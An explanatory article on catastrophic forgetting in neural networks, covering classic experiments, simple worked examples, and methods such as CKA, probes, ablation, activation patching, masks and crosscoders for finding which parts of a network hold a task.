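# Catastrophic Forgetting and Where Neural Networks Hold Their Tasks

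## What is catastrophic forgetting, and what does it mean for a part of a network to hold a task?

Catastrophic forgetting is a large drop in a neural network's performance on earlier tasks, caused by later training. It is the main obstacle to continual learning, which means training one network on a sequence of tasks or data sources with little or no access to the earlier data. A network stores everything it has learned in one set of numbers, so researchers have long asked whether each task occupies an identifiable part of that set, and whether protecting that part would prevent the network from forgetting the task.

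A network consists of units arranged in layers, with each layer feeding the next. Each unit takes numbers from other units, multiplies each one by a number called a weight, and adds up the products. It then passes on the result, usually after a non-linear step such as replacing negative values with zero. The pattern of activity that an input produces in a layer is the layer's representation of that input. The final layer, or output head, turns the last representation into an answer, and a network that handles several tasks may have one output head for each.

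Training sets a network's weights. A loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones, and gradient descent repeatedly shifts each weight a little in whichever direction lowers the loss on the current examples. Nothing in this procedure uses examples from an earlier task, so it will change a weight that the old task depends on if the change helps the new task.

### The addition experiment

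The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 how severe catastrophic forgetting can be, in an experiment that French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. They first trained a standard network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within one to five passes through the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell to 20%. Five passes later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth pass the network got none of the old sums right. Even 1+2 and 2+1, which belonged to both sets, went wrong at first.

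In a classic 1959 memory experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first list faded gradually. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a version of this task, and it lost almost all of the first list after an amount of new training that left people remembering about half. They tried adding units, changing the learning rate, giving the network extra training on the first list and freezing some of the connections, but none of these changes solved the problem. Roger Ratcliff reported similar losses in 1990 across networks of several sizes and types.

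Researchers knew that new training would disturb old weights, but the severity of the forgetting surprised them. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) notes that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the many small changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. The network usually has enough capacity for both tasks, since it can learn both if the trainer mixes their examples together. Some setting of the weights therefore works for both, but training on one task after the other either fails to find that setting or moves away from it.

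### A network with two weights

The smallest possible network shows why. It has two inputs and two weights, and its output is

y = w1·x1 + w2·x2.

If the loss is half the squared error, ½(y − t)², where t is the target, then gradient descent changes the weights by −η(y − t)·(x1, x2), where η is a small step size. So every step moves the weights in the direction of the input or directly opposite to it.

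Task A has the input (1, 1) and the target 2. Starting from weights of (0, 0), training raises both weights equally and stops at (1, 1), where the output is 2. A second task has the input (1, 0) and the target 0. The network first outputs 1 for this input, so training lowers the first weight, the only one that affects this output, to 0. The weights are now (0, 1), and task A's output has fallen from 2 to 1, even though the second round of training did not aim to change it.

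If training starts again from the weights (1, 1), but on the input (1, −1) with the target 2, the output starts at 0. Training then raises the first weight and lowers the second until the weights reach (2, 0). Task A's output is still 2 + 0 = 2.

What separates the two cases is the overlap between the inputs. A step on a new task B changes task A's output by

−η(y_B − t_B)·(x_A · x_B),

where the last factor is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. For (1, 1) and (1, 0) it is 1. For (1, 1) and (1, −1) it is 0, because the two inputs are at right angles, and no amount of training on one can touch the output for the other. Overlap does harm only when the new task also demands a change: had its target for (1, 0) been 1, the network would already have been right and nothing would have moved.

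The harmless task moved the weights further than the harmful one did, because it changed both weights by 1 while the harmful task changed only one of them. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to how much a network has forgotten, including when a study reports that some layer "changed most".

In the example, the setting (0, 2) satisfies both task A and the harmful task, and alternating between the two tasks reaches it through smaller and smaller corrections. The same arithmetic applies in a real network, but every layer after the first takes representations as its input. Training changes these representations, so the overlap between two tasks can grow or shrink as training proceeds. French attributed catastrophic forgetting largely to overlap between these internal representations.

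### Measuring the loss

Studies usually measure forgetting as a drop in accuracy. If a(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i, then the forgetting of task j after T tasks is a(j, j) − a(T, j). Studies commonly average this over all tasks but the last. For the addition network, forgetting is 100 percentage points. The same quantity with its sign reversed is called backward transfer, since later training can in principle improve accuracy on an earlier task.

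Average accuracy can't distinguish forgetting from a failure to learn. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a network with 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one with 100% and 0%, although the first network has forgotten everything and the second has learned nothing new. The drop in accuracy on an old task is also an incomplete measure of forgetting, because it reflects only the network's behaviour. French describes experiments in which a network that failed every old item could relearn the set very quickly, so some effect of the old training must have survived.

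How much a network appears to forget also depends on what the test asks of it. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, distinguish three settings:

- In task-incremental learning the network receives the identity of the task along with the input. Learning the piano and then the violin is like this, since the player can see which instrument is at hand.
- In domain-incremental learning the inputs change but the possible answers stay the same, as when a driving system meets snow after training in sunshine. The network does not learn which domain an input comes from.
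- In class-incremental learning the network must choose among all the classes it has met so far. After cats and dogs, then cows and horses, it has to tell a cat from a cow.

Domain-incremental problems occur in factories. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. New configurations kept arriving while the old ones stayed in service, and there was too much sensor data to store it all and retrain repeatedly. Continual learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, which included plain fine-tuning, where an already trained network is trained further on new data.

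Van de Ven and colleagues used the same two image sets in all three settings. They split MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into five tasks of two digits each, and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, into ten tasks of ten classes each. The table gives the final accuracy in percent, averaged over all tasks. "Replay" here means that the network stored 100 examples of each class and kept training on them alongside the new data.

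| Images and training | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one task after another | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| Digits, with replay | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Digits, all tasks together | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Photographs, one task after another | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| Photographs, with replay | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Photographs, all tasks together | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

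A score of 19.9% is almost exactly what a network would get by classifying the last two digits correctly and the other eight incorrectly. The same digits in the same order give 84.3% when each task has its own output head and the network is told which task it is doing (guessing would give 50%). Some of the apparent forgetting in the class-incremental column must therefore be something other than lost knowledge. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that a network that has learned 0 against 1, and later 2 against 3, has never had to tell 1 from 2, so remembering both tasks perfectly would still not be enough to classify all four digits.

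In the photograph runs, the experimenters had trained the lower, image-processing layers on other pictures beforehand and kept them frozen throughout. The collapse to 7.7% therefore came entirely from changes to the two layers above them and the output head.

Replay means mixing stored examples from earlier tasks into later training. The network then minimises the loss on the new data plus the loss on the old, which approximates the mixed training that avoids forgetting. Replay works well in all three settings, but it requires keeping the old data and training on it again.

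Freezing every weight in a network prevents forgetting, but it also prevents the network from learning anything new. Every method for reducing forgetting therefore has to balance stability, the retention of old abilities, against plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks. Judging a method requires measuring both how much the network forgot and how well it learned the new task.

### Language models after release

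Catastrophic forgetting is an expensive problem for language models. Developers train a model on an enormous body of text, then train it in further stages to follow instructions or learn new skills, and each stage can damage what the earlier ones built. Kumar (2025) observes in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* that continued training on a new language causes catastrophic forgetting of the old ones, and that outsiders cannot replay the original data because developers tend not to release it.

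Most deployed models do not learn from their users by changing their weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from early 2026, explains that developers freeze a model's weights at release, and that a chatbot's apparent memory of a user is a separate store of text the model can consult. Freezing weights was still normal practice in late November 2026, according to Downes (2026) in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a commentary on a research paper of the same name. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argued the same week that models' lack of basic learning abilities makes them less useful at work.

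In *我们距离RSI还有多远* ("How far are we from RSI?"), 张 reports a conversation with Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten. O'Neill described how the coding tool Cursor updates its Composer model. Every five hours, the developers test a new version on internal benchmarks, deploying it if it has improved and discarding it if it has not. But he also said that after hundreds of small updates for a single customer or task, models trained by ordinary fine-tuning begin to lose general abilities they had learned earlier. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own attempts, changes the weights much less and preserves more of these abilities, but adds little new knowledge. This is a practitioner's account without published measurements, but it describes the stability–plasticity trade-off in a commercial setting.

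In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan and colleagues describe a model with 27 billion weights that edited some of them directly. Its best edit raised accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But each session starts again from the original weights, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The gains therefore do not accumulate, and the experiment does not show what a long series of such edits would do to earlier abilities. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic than most and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

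### Candidate parts, and three senses of "holds"

If a task does have a place in the network, the place could be any of several kinds of thing. Researchers have looked at:

- a layer, a single unit or a single weight;
- an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, found in transformers (the design behind today's language models);
- a circuit, meaning a set of components that together carry out one behaviour;
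- a feature direction, explained below;
- an expert, one of several parallel sub-networks within a layer, of which the model uses only a few for each input;
- a memory slot, one entry in a large trainable table from which the model reads a few entries at a time.

A feature is a property of the input that a layer encodes, such as a text being in French or a picture containing fur. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction. If a layer has 1,000 units, their activities are the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and the further that point lies along the "French" direction, the more strongly the layer encodes French. The direction may run along the axis of one unit, but more often it involves many units.

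That space has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. A layer can encode more features than that if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works reasonably well as long as few of the features occur together. It causes problems for continual learning because a weight change made for one feature also alters the response to every feature whose direction overlaps with it. This is the harmful case of the two-weight network on a larger scale, and it shows that separate features need not have separate weights.

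The word "holds" is also ambiguous, and much disagreement about where networks keep their tasks comes from confusing three meanings. The weakest is that the information is present, so someone could work out the answer from the part's activity, even if the network doesn't use it. For example, a layer's activity might indicate whether a photograph was taken indoors even though the readout, the later computation that extracts information from the layer, doesn't use this.

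A stronger claim is that the part is necessary, meaning that performance on the task falls when an experimenter removes it. A necessary part need not be specific to the task, since removing the first layer of an image classifier ruins its performance on every task. A part is sufficient if it can perform the task with the rest of the network switched off or held at some neutral level. Two duplicate units can each be sufficient while neither is necessary, since either can perform the task without the other.

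The two-weight network shows how much these senses of "holds" can differ. At (1, 1), both weights are necessary for task A and neither is sufficient, since deleting either one drops the output to 1. At (2, 0), the first weight is necessary and sufficient, and the second is irrelevant. The network performs task A perfectly in both states, and it moved from one to the other by learning an unrelated task. So the weights that hold a task can change without any forgetting, and a map of important weights drawn after the first task may be out of date after the second. Each sense of "holds" also needs its own kind of test. Probes test whether information is present, while patching and masks intervene in the network to find out which parts the task depends on.

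## How do researchers find which parts a task depends on?

To see forgetting inside a network, researchers can save a copy before training on the new task and compare it with the network afterwards. Comparing the weights is easy but misleading, as the two-weight network showed, so researchers often compare representations instead. They feed the same old-task examples to both versions and record a layer's activity in each.

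### Centred kernel alignment

A common score for this comparison is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Let X be a table of the layer's activity before the new task, with one row per example and one column per unit, and let Y be the same table afterwards. After subtracting each column's average,

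CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The top of the fraction is equal to a sum over all pairs of examples: the dot product of the pair's activity in X, times their dot product in Y. The score is close to 1 if examples that produced similar activity before the new task still do so afterwards, and close to 0 if the two patterns of similarity are unrelated. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), for example, used it in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* to compare how much each layer of an image classifier changed during a second task.

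CKA measures change, so it doesn't test any of the three senses of "holds". The score can also stay high after a harmful change. Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to ignore rotations and uniform scaling, because two networks may encode the same thing in different units. But an output head with fixed weights is sensitive to both. Suppose a layer has two units, with activity (1, 0) for every cat and (0, 1) for every dog. If later training swaps the two units, CKA between the old and new activity is exactly 1, but the old output head classifies every cat as a dog.

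Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) found a less extreme case in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, using a small simulated network whose features they knew in advance. Later tasks used the same features in the same way as earlier tasks, but training on the later tasks made the feature vectors about 44% longer. The old readout had been fitted to the shorter vectors, and it lost 21% of its accuracy while CKA stayed high.

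CKA can also miss lost information, because it gives most weight to the directions along which activity varies most, and a task may depend on the others. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with those that varied least. They compared the CKA distance between the original and damaged layers with the distance between two networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The damage produced the larger distance only after they had deleted 97% of the directions. By then, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the layer to tell positive from negative reviews had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

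### Linear probes

The classifier in that experiment was a linear probe. To build one, a researcher freezes the network and trains a new linear classifier on a layer's activity, using labelled examples of the old task. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on examples it was not trained on. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) define representation forgetting as the drop in this accuracy between two points in the network's training, with a new probe trained at each point.

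A probe can show that a network contains information about a task, but not whether the network uses it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) examines methods that deliberately make an image classifier forget one class. Several of them reduced the network's accuracy on that class to zero, yet a probe could still recognise the class well.

A successful probe also does not show that the information survived from the old task. A network that learns to recognise dogs may develop features for fur and ears, and a new probe can use those features to recognise cats even if nothing remains of the training on cats. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*. They trained one network on a sequence of 19 image tasks and a second network on the same sequence with one task left out, then probed both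 for the missing task. They repeated this for each of the first nine tasks. Just after the first network had learned the task, its probe scored 12 to 23 percentage points higher than the second network's. By the end of the sequence, the lead was between 0.1 and 2.3 points, so nearly everything the probe could still use was available from the other tasks.

### Freezing and resetting layers

Observing a network's activity cannot establish what a task depends on, so researchers also intervene. Ramasesh and colleagues froze a block of layers, starting from the input, while the network learned its second task. If the network still learns that task well, it does not need to change the frozen layers, though it may still depend on them. The unfrozen layers may take over work that the frozen ones would otherwise have done, so freezing shows which layers can learn the new task, and these may not be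 the ones that would learn it in ordinary training.

They also reset a block of layers to its old values after the second task, left the other layers as they were, and measured accuracy on the first task without retraining. If accuracy recovers, the block's old values are enough to perform the first task when combined with the other layers' new values.

A failed reset is harder to interpret, because the restored layers have to work with layers that have changed. The two-weight network still performed task A at (2, 0), after the harmless second task. Resetting the first weight to its old value of 1 gives (1, 0) and an output of 1 instead of 2, so the reset damages a task the network had not forgotten.

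Researchers also use resets to study networks trained on a single task. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset one layer of a trained network at a time to its random starting values, or to values saved early in training. They called a layer "critical" if this hurt performance and "ambient" if it barely did. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) recounts that the later layers of common image classifiers tended to change a lot during training, yet were robust to such resets, even to their starting values. So in real networks too, the size of a weight change is a misleading guide to how much a task depends on it.

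### Ablation

Researchers can directly test whether a task needs a component by ablating it, which means running the network with the component's contribution removed. They can set its output to zero, hold it at its average, or replace it with the output it gave for some other input (resample ablation).

The choice of replacement value can affect the result. A component may never normally output zero, and *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score text, cautions that zeroing can create activity unlike anything in normal operation. If a unit's output is always close to 5, it carries almost no information about the input, but setting it to 0 may still break every later calculation that relies on the 5.

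Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because other components compensate. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers read, so a later component's output depends on what the earlier ones have added. Suppose the correct total is 1. An earlier unit adds a = 1, and a later unit adds whatever is still missing, max(0, 1 − a), which is normally 0. If a researcher ablates the earlier unit, the later one adds 1 and the total doesn't change, so the earlier unit isn't necessary even though it normally supplies the whole total.

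*The Hydra Effect* (2023) showed that in language models, too, when one attention layer is missing, another can make up for it. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches units off during training and so directly encourages backups to develop. The paper also found late layers that normally lower the score of the most likely next word. If an ablation has already lowered that score, these layers may lower it less than usual, which would offset part of the drop.

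*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures how much the rest of a network compensates when a single attention head is ablated, using Pythia-1B, a small open model. It compares the head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next word with the fall in that score after ablation. If a head contributes 2 points but the score falls by only 0.5, the rest of the network has made up 1.5. The network compensated for many heads in the later layers, though usually not fully. A small drop after a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

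### Activation patching

Activation patching copies a component's activity from one run of the network into another. The two runs use inputs that differ in a controlled way, such as "The keys on the table", which should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table", which should be followed by "is". Researchers call one input clean and the other corrupted.

The direction of the copying determines what the test shows, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains. Copying clean activity into the corrupted run is called denoising (or causal tracing, a name familiar from studies of where models store facts). If this restores "are", the component's activity was sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activity into the clean run is called noising, and if it destroys "are", the clean activity was necessary. A typical score for denoising is

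(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is the model's preference for "are" over "is" in that run. A score of 1 means full recovery. "Sufficient" has a weaker meaning here than in the definition given earlier, since the rest of the network is still running and may be doing most of the work.

Patching shares some of ablation's problems. The copied activity may not fit its new context. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a behaviour may have several redundant circuits or depend on activity spread over many components. It recommends combining patching with ablation and checking the result on new examples.

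Patching a single direction within a layer can produce a subtler error, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls an interpretability illusion. Imagine a layer with two units. Unit 1 is 1 for the clean input and −1 for the corrupted one, but no later part of the network uses it. Unit 2 is always 0, but changing it would change the output. If a researcher patches the clean value along the diagonal direction (1, 1) into the corrupted run, the activity changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This switches on unit 2 and changes the output. The behaviour therefore appears to depend on the diagonal direction, although the layer normally plays no part in it.

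The most useful variant for studying training copies activity between two versions of a model on the same input. Prakash and colleagues call this cross-model activation patching in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). They copied the outputs of attention heads from fine-tuned models into the original model to find which heads accounted for the improvement. Copying activity from an older version into one that has forgotten a task would test which changes caused the loss.

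### Learned masks and grafting

Ablation and patching usually test one component at a time. To search over combinations, researchers can learn a mask. They give every weight or attention head a number between 0 (leave out) and 1 (keep), then use gradient descent to adjust these numbers, with the network's own weights fixed, until a small selection reproduces the behaviour.

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) used a version called grafting in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They combined the weights of a language model from before and after fine-tuning:

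grafted weights = γ · (fine-tuned weights) + (1 − γ) · (original weights),

where γ is 1 for each weight in the graft and 0 for every other weight. The search started from the weights that had moved furthest, then added and dropped weights over 100 steps to reduce errors on the task. With RoBERTa-base, a model of roughly 100 million weights, a graft of fewer than 8,500 (0.01% of the total) generally recovered over 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. A selection of the same size made up only of the furthest-moving weights did much worse.

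A graft tests whether the selected weights are enough for the task when all the other weights keep their original values. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the other weights to zero instead, even selections of 90% of the weights failed without retraining. In models fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, a popular variant of gradient descent, they also found no small graft that worked well unless training had penalised changes to the weights.

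More than one selection of weights can be sufficient. Suppose fine-tuning moves the two-weight network from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and its output for the input (1, 1) counts as "yes" when it is above 0.5. Grafting either weight alone gives an output of 1, which is the right answer. The two grafts share no weights, and the search could return either.

Real models provide indirect evidence of the same thing. Panigrahi and colleagues reported that training only RoBERTa's biases, the constants that units add to their weighted sums, gave about the same accuracy as training everything. But grafting only the biases from a fully fine-tuned model did not work. This suggests that the biases can hold the task, but ordinary fine-tuning puts it elsewhere.

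Comparisons between masks are hard to interpret when different masks can work equally well. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) learned masks over the attention heads of a language model with 3 billion weights. The mask for the original model contained 297 heads. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, the mask contained about 265, including only a little over half of the original ones. Each set of heads fully reproduced its own model's performance on the test task. Fine-tuning may have reorganised the circuit, or the search may have settled on a different set that works equally well. Repeating the search on one unchanged model would show how much the masks vary without fine-tuning. The 297 heads are also just over half of all the heads in the model, so the mask does little to narrow down where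 the task is held.

### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

Units, heads and weights may all be the wrong things to look at if features overlap in superposition. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the features. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the recorded activity of one layer. If that activity is a, the autoencoder computes

f = g(W_enc a + b_enc), and then a ≈ W_dec f + b_dec.

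The list f has more entries than the layer has units, and the function g sets most of them to zero. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and a large sum of the entries in f, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct each input from a few active entries. Each entry is a candidate feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. Together, the columns are called a dictionary.

If two autoencoders were trained separately on two versions of a network, a researcher would have no way of knowing that entry 12 in one dictionary corresponds to entry 80 in the other. A crosscoder avoids this problem because it is trained on all the versions together. It combines their activity for the same input into one shared list f, then reconstructs each version's activity with a separate decoder. Column 12 of each decoder therefore describes the same candidate feature at a different stage of training.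 A researcher can measure whether the column's direction has changed or its length has shrunk, as Masip and colleagues did for a vision network that learned five tasks in turn.

A crosscoder tests whether a feature is present in each version of a network. To show that a task needs the feature, researchers still have to intervene, for example by removing the feature's direction from the layer's activity. The crosscoder's shared list also gives each feature a single level of activity for each input, which applies to every version. If a feature begins to respond to different pictures after later training, the crosscoder can't record this as a change in when that feature is active.

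Autoencoders trained with different random seeds, the numbers that set their starting weights, may also find different features. Masip and colleagues list this as a known problem with the method, citing work from 2025, and leave open how much it affects their own results. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction from few active entries, and several dictionaries may achieve that about equally well. One might have a single entry for dogs where another has separate entries for long-haired and short-haired dogs. If a feature appears with only one seed, its disappearance during later training may be due more to the choice of dictionary than to a change in the network.

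### Three tests on one network

A hypothetical network detects cats in photographs. Its last layer has four units. The output head multiplies each unit's activity by a weight, adds the results, and returns "cat" if the total is above 2.5. Half of the test photographs show cats.

| Unit | Activity, cat | Activity, no cat | Output weight | Probe on this unit | Network with this unit set to 0 | Network with only this unit kept |
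|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The intact network's total is 4 for a cat and 2 for anything else, so it is always right. A probe finds the answer in units 1, 2 and 3, although the output head doesn't use unit 1. Ablation identifies only unit 4, whose value is the same for every photograph. Removing unit 4 lowers the total for a cat to 2, so the network misses every cat. Removing only unit 2 or only unit 3 causes no errors, because the other is enough. For the mask in the last column, the experimenter holds every unit outside the selection at its value for a photograph without a cat. Selecting either unit 2 or unit 3 alone is then sufficient, with totals of 3 for a cat and 2 for anything else, so a search for the smallest mask will return one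 or the other.

Protecting this ability during later training would require protecting units 2, 3 and 4, but none of the three tests identifies exactly this set. Unit 3 needs protection even though it is redundant. If a new task made it active for every photograph, the total for a photograph without a cat would rise to 3, and the network would classify every photograph as containing a cat.

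## Do networks divide tasks among separate parts by themselves?

Ordinary training lets a network use any weight for any task. Gradient descent might still store different tasks in different weights, and later training could then preserve an old task by leaving those weights unchanged. In experiments, some division arises on its own, but it is usually partial, and the separate parts often handle steps shared by several tasks rather than whole tasks.

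### Learning to add twice

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested whether trained networks use different weights for different functions and whether they reuse the same weights when they must perform a function twice. For each function, the researchers learned a mask over the individual weights and deleted the weights outside it.

In one experiment, a network either added or multiplied two numbers, keeping the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input indicated which to perform. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in between, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When the experimenters kept only the addition weights of a feedforward network (one without loops), it tended to add even when the input indicated multiplication.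 In the same test, an LSTM, which processes its input over several steps and carries a memory between them, tended to give invalid answers, so its two operations were more entangled. Csordás and colleagues warned that even the feedforward network's cleaner separation might be too weak to prevent forgetting.

A second experiment tested whether networks reuse weights for the same operation. Each network had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each sum. One adder would have been enough for both, but the masks for the two sums had few weights in common. Deleting every weight in the mask for the first sum left the LSTM with 2% accuracy on that sum and 100% on the other. The feedforward network scored 20% and 94%. The networks had therefore learned addition twice. The deletion test is stronger evidence for this than the masks alone, since a mask search can return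 any one of several sets of weights that work.

Reuse may be hard to learn because it requires routing. To share an adder, a network must bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same format and send each result to the right output. In a standard network, the same weights move and transform information, and these two functions seem hard to separate through training.

The same thing happened when tasks arrived one after another. Each task was to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels had been shuffled in a fixed way that differed between tasks. A new first layer could undo the shuffle, so all later layers could stay the same. The experimenters therefore reset the first layer for every task, froze the later weights that earlier tasks used, and trained the rest. The tasks shared few weights until the free ones ran out, which happened first in the output layer. When the experimenters started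 the search with a strong preference for old weights, the tasks did share heavily in the later layers, which shows that a shared solution existed but training did not find it without that preference.

Image classifiers can have weights that serve mainly one class, even though different classes can use the same features. When Csordás and colleagues deleted the weights that only one class needed, accuracy fell sharply on that class and only a little on the others. Without the airplane weights, the network labelled airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds.

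### Tasks built from shared steps

Other networks reuse their parts extensively. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks on 15 short tasks from neuroscience. The units in a recurrent network feed their activity back into the network at every time step. In the task MemoryPro, the network receives a direction, holds it through a delay and responds in that direction. MemoryAnti is the same except that the network responds in the opposite direction. All the tasks use the same stimulus inputs and outputs, and a "rule" input indicates the current task.

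The networks developed a ring of fixed points to hold a direction through the delay. A fixed point is a pattern of activity that stays the same for as long as the input does. Each point on the ring represents one direction, so activity that settles there preserves that direction. Driscoll and colleagues use the term "dynamical motif" for a recurring structure like this ring that performs one computation.

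The experimenters tested whether MemoryPro and MemoryAnti use the same ring by changing the rule input from one task's value to the other's in small steps and locating the fixed points at each step. The ring moved smoothly and never broke up, which suggests that the two tasks share one ring. For some other pairs of tasks, the relevant fixed point jumped to a distant place partway through. Those tasks probably use separate motifs, although the experimenters could not rule out a smooth path through other input values.

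Networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, also shared motifs, so lack of space does not explain the sharing. But three of the 15 tasks contained a step unlike anything in the others, and the networks developed a separate motif for each. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports a similar pattern in 20 networks trained on five decision tasks. Activity for four of the tasks lay along largely the same directions, while activity for the fifth, which relied heavily on working memory, lay nearly at right angles to the rest.

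Driscoll and colleagues also found clusters of units that were active in similar steps of different tasks. Switching off a cluster damaged the tasks that used its motif and had little effect on most others. Each cluster in these networks therefore handles a step of a task. Protecting the MemoryAnti task would mean protecting several clusters, most of which other tasks also use.

This kind of sharing can prevent forgetting. The experimenters trained a network on every task except MemoryAnti, then taught it MemoryAnti by training only the weights from that task's rule input. The recurrent weights did not change, so the network did not forget the old tasks. Earlier training on just two tasks that together contained the necessary motifs worked about as well as training on all 14. Without earlier practice at responding in the opposite direction, the network learned MemoryAnti much more slowly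 or failed to learn it. Two of the three tasks with unusual steps were also hard to learn this way.

These experiments built on earlier ones in which a single recurrent network learned 20 tasks and its units formed about 15 clusters. Across many versions of that network, the number of clusters depended mainly on the function that turned a unit's summed input into its activity. When activity could grow without limit, most networks formed more than five clusters. When activity levelled off at a maximum, about 80% formed only two, the fewest the analysis allowed. Driscoll and colleagues later found similar clusters in one kind of network whose unit activity levels off but can also be negative. These clusters lie along directions that involve many units, so examining units one at a time misses them.

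The training method also affects whether a network divides its tasks among separate parts. Two of the 20 tasks required the network to judge one stimulus and ignore another, and the stimulus judged in one task was ignored in the other. Ordinary training produced one group of units for each task and a third group for both, and removing a task's own group ruined only that task. When a network instead learned its tasks in sequence, under a method that limits changes to important weights, most units served both tasks about equally. The same mixing appeared when the experimenters simply allowed only some weights to change, so the restriction on the weights is a likelier cause than the order of the tasks. A division seen after ordinary training may therefore not form when the training method also protects old tasks.

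### Separate wiring without separate function

Wiring a network in two halves might lead it to divide its labour between them. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built a network from two recurrent halves of 100 units and showed each half a different handwritten digit. The network had to return one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if only one was odd. Each half could therefore specialise in its own digit and receive a single bit from the other half, indicating whether the other digit was odd or even.

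They varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the halves that the network actually had, and measured the specialisation of each half as

(own − other) / (own + other),

where "own" is a score for how strongly the half is tied to its own digit, and "other" is the score for the other half's digit. A value of 1 means complete specialisation and 0 means none. They computed the scores in three ways, one of which was a probe. The probe had to read the digit through a bottleneck of five units, because a probe on all 100 could recognise digits very well even when the recurrent weights were random.

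On the probe measure, specialisation began to rise only when p fell below 1%, or fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. A measure based on learned masks showed a substantial rise once p fell below about 11%. There could be almost no specialisation at 18%, even though a diagram of the wiring would still show two distinct halves.

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), a later version with smaller halves, examined which other conditions matter. Specialisation was weaker when the two digits tended to match, since one then helped to predict the other. It was stronger when units and connections were scarce. If both halves received both digits, they specialised only when each was too small to recognise both. Giving each half its own output and using the more confident one also reduced specialisation, because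 one half often determined all the answers and so had to recognise both digits.

Specialisation even changed while the network was processing a single pair of digits. When the halves had many connections between them, specialisation collapsed as soon as they began to communicate. It continued to fall with noisy images, which made it useful for the halves to keep exchanging information. A map of which half holds which digit can therefore become wrong from one time step to the next.

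### Small regions in fine-tuned language models

The tiny grafts of Panigrahi and colleagues seem to show a much sharper division, but they depended on how the network was trained. Plain gradient descent on a single task produced such small regions. AdamW produced them only when training penalised changes to the weights, though it reached similar accuracy without the penalty. Networks with similar accuracy on a task can therefore differ greatly in how localised that task is.

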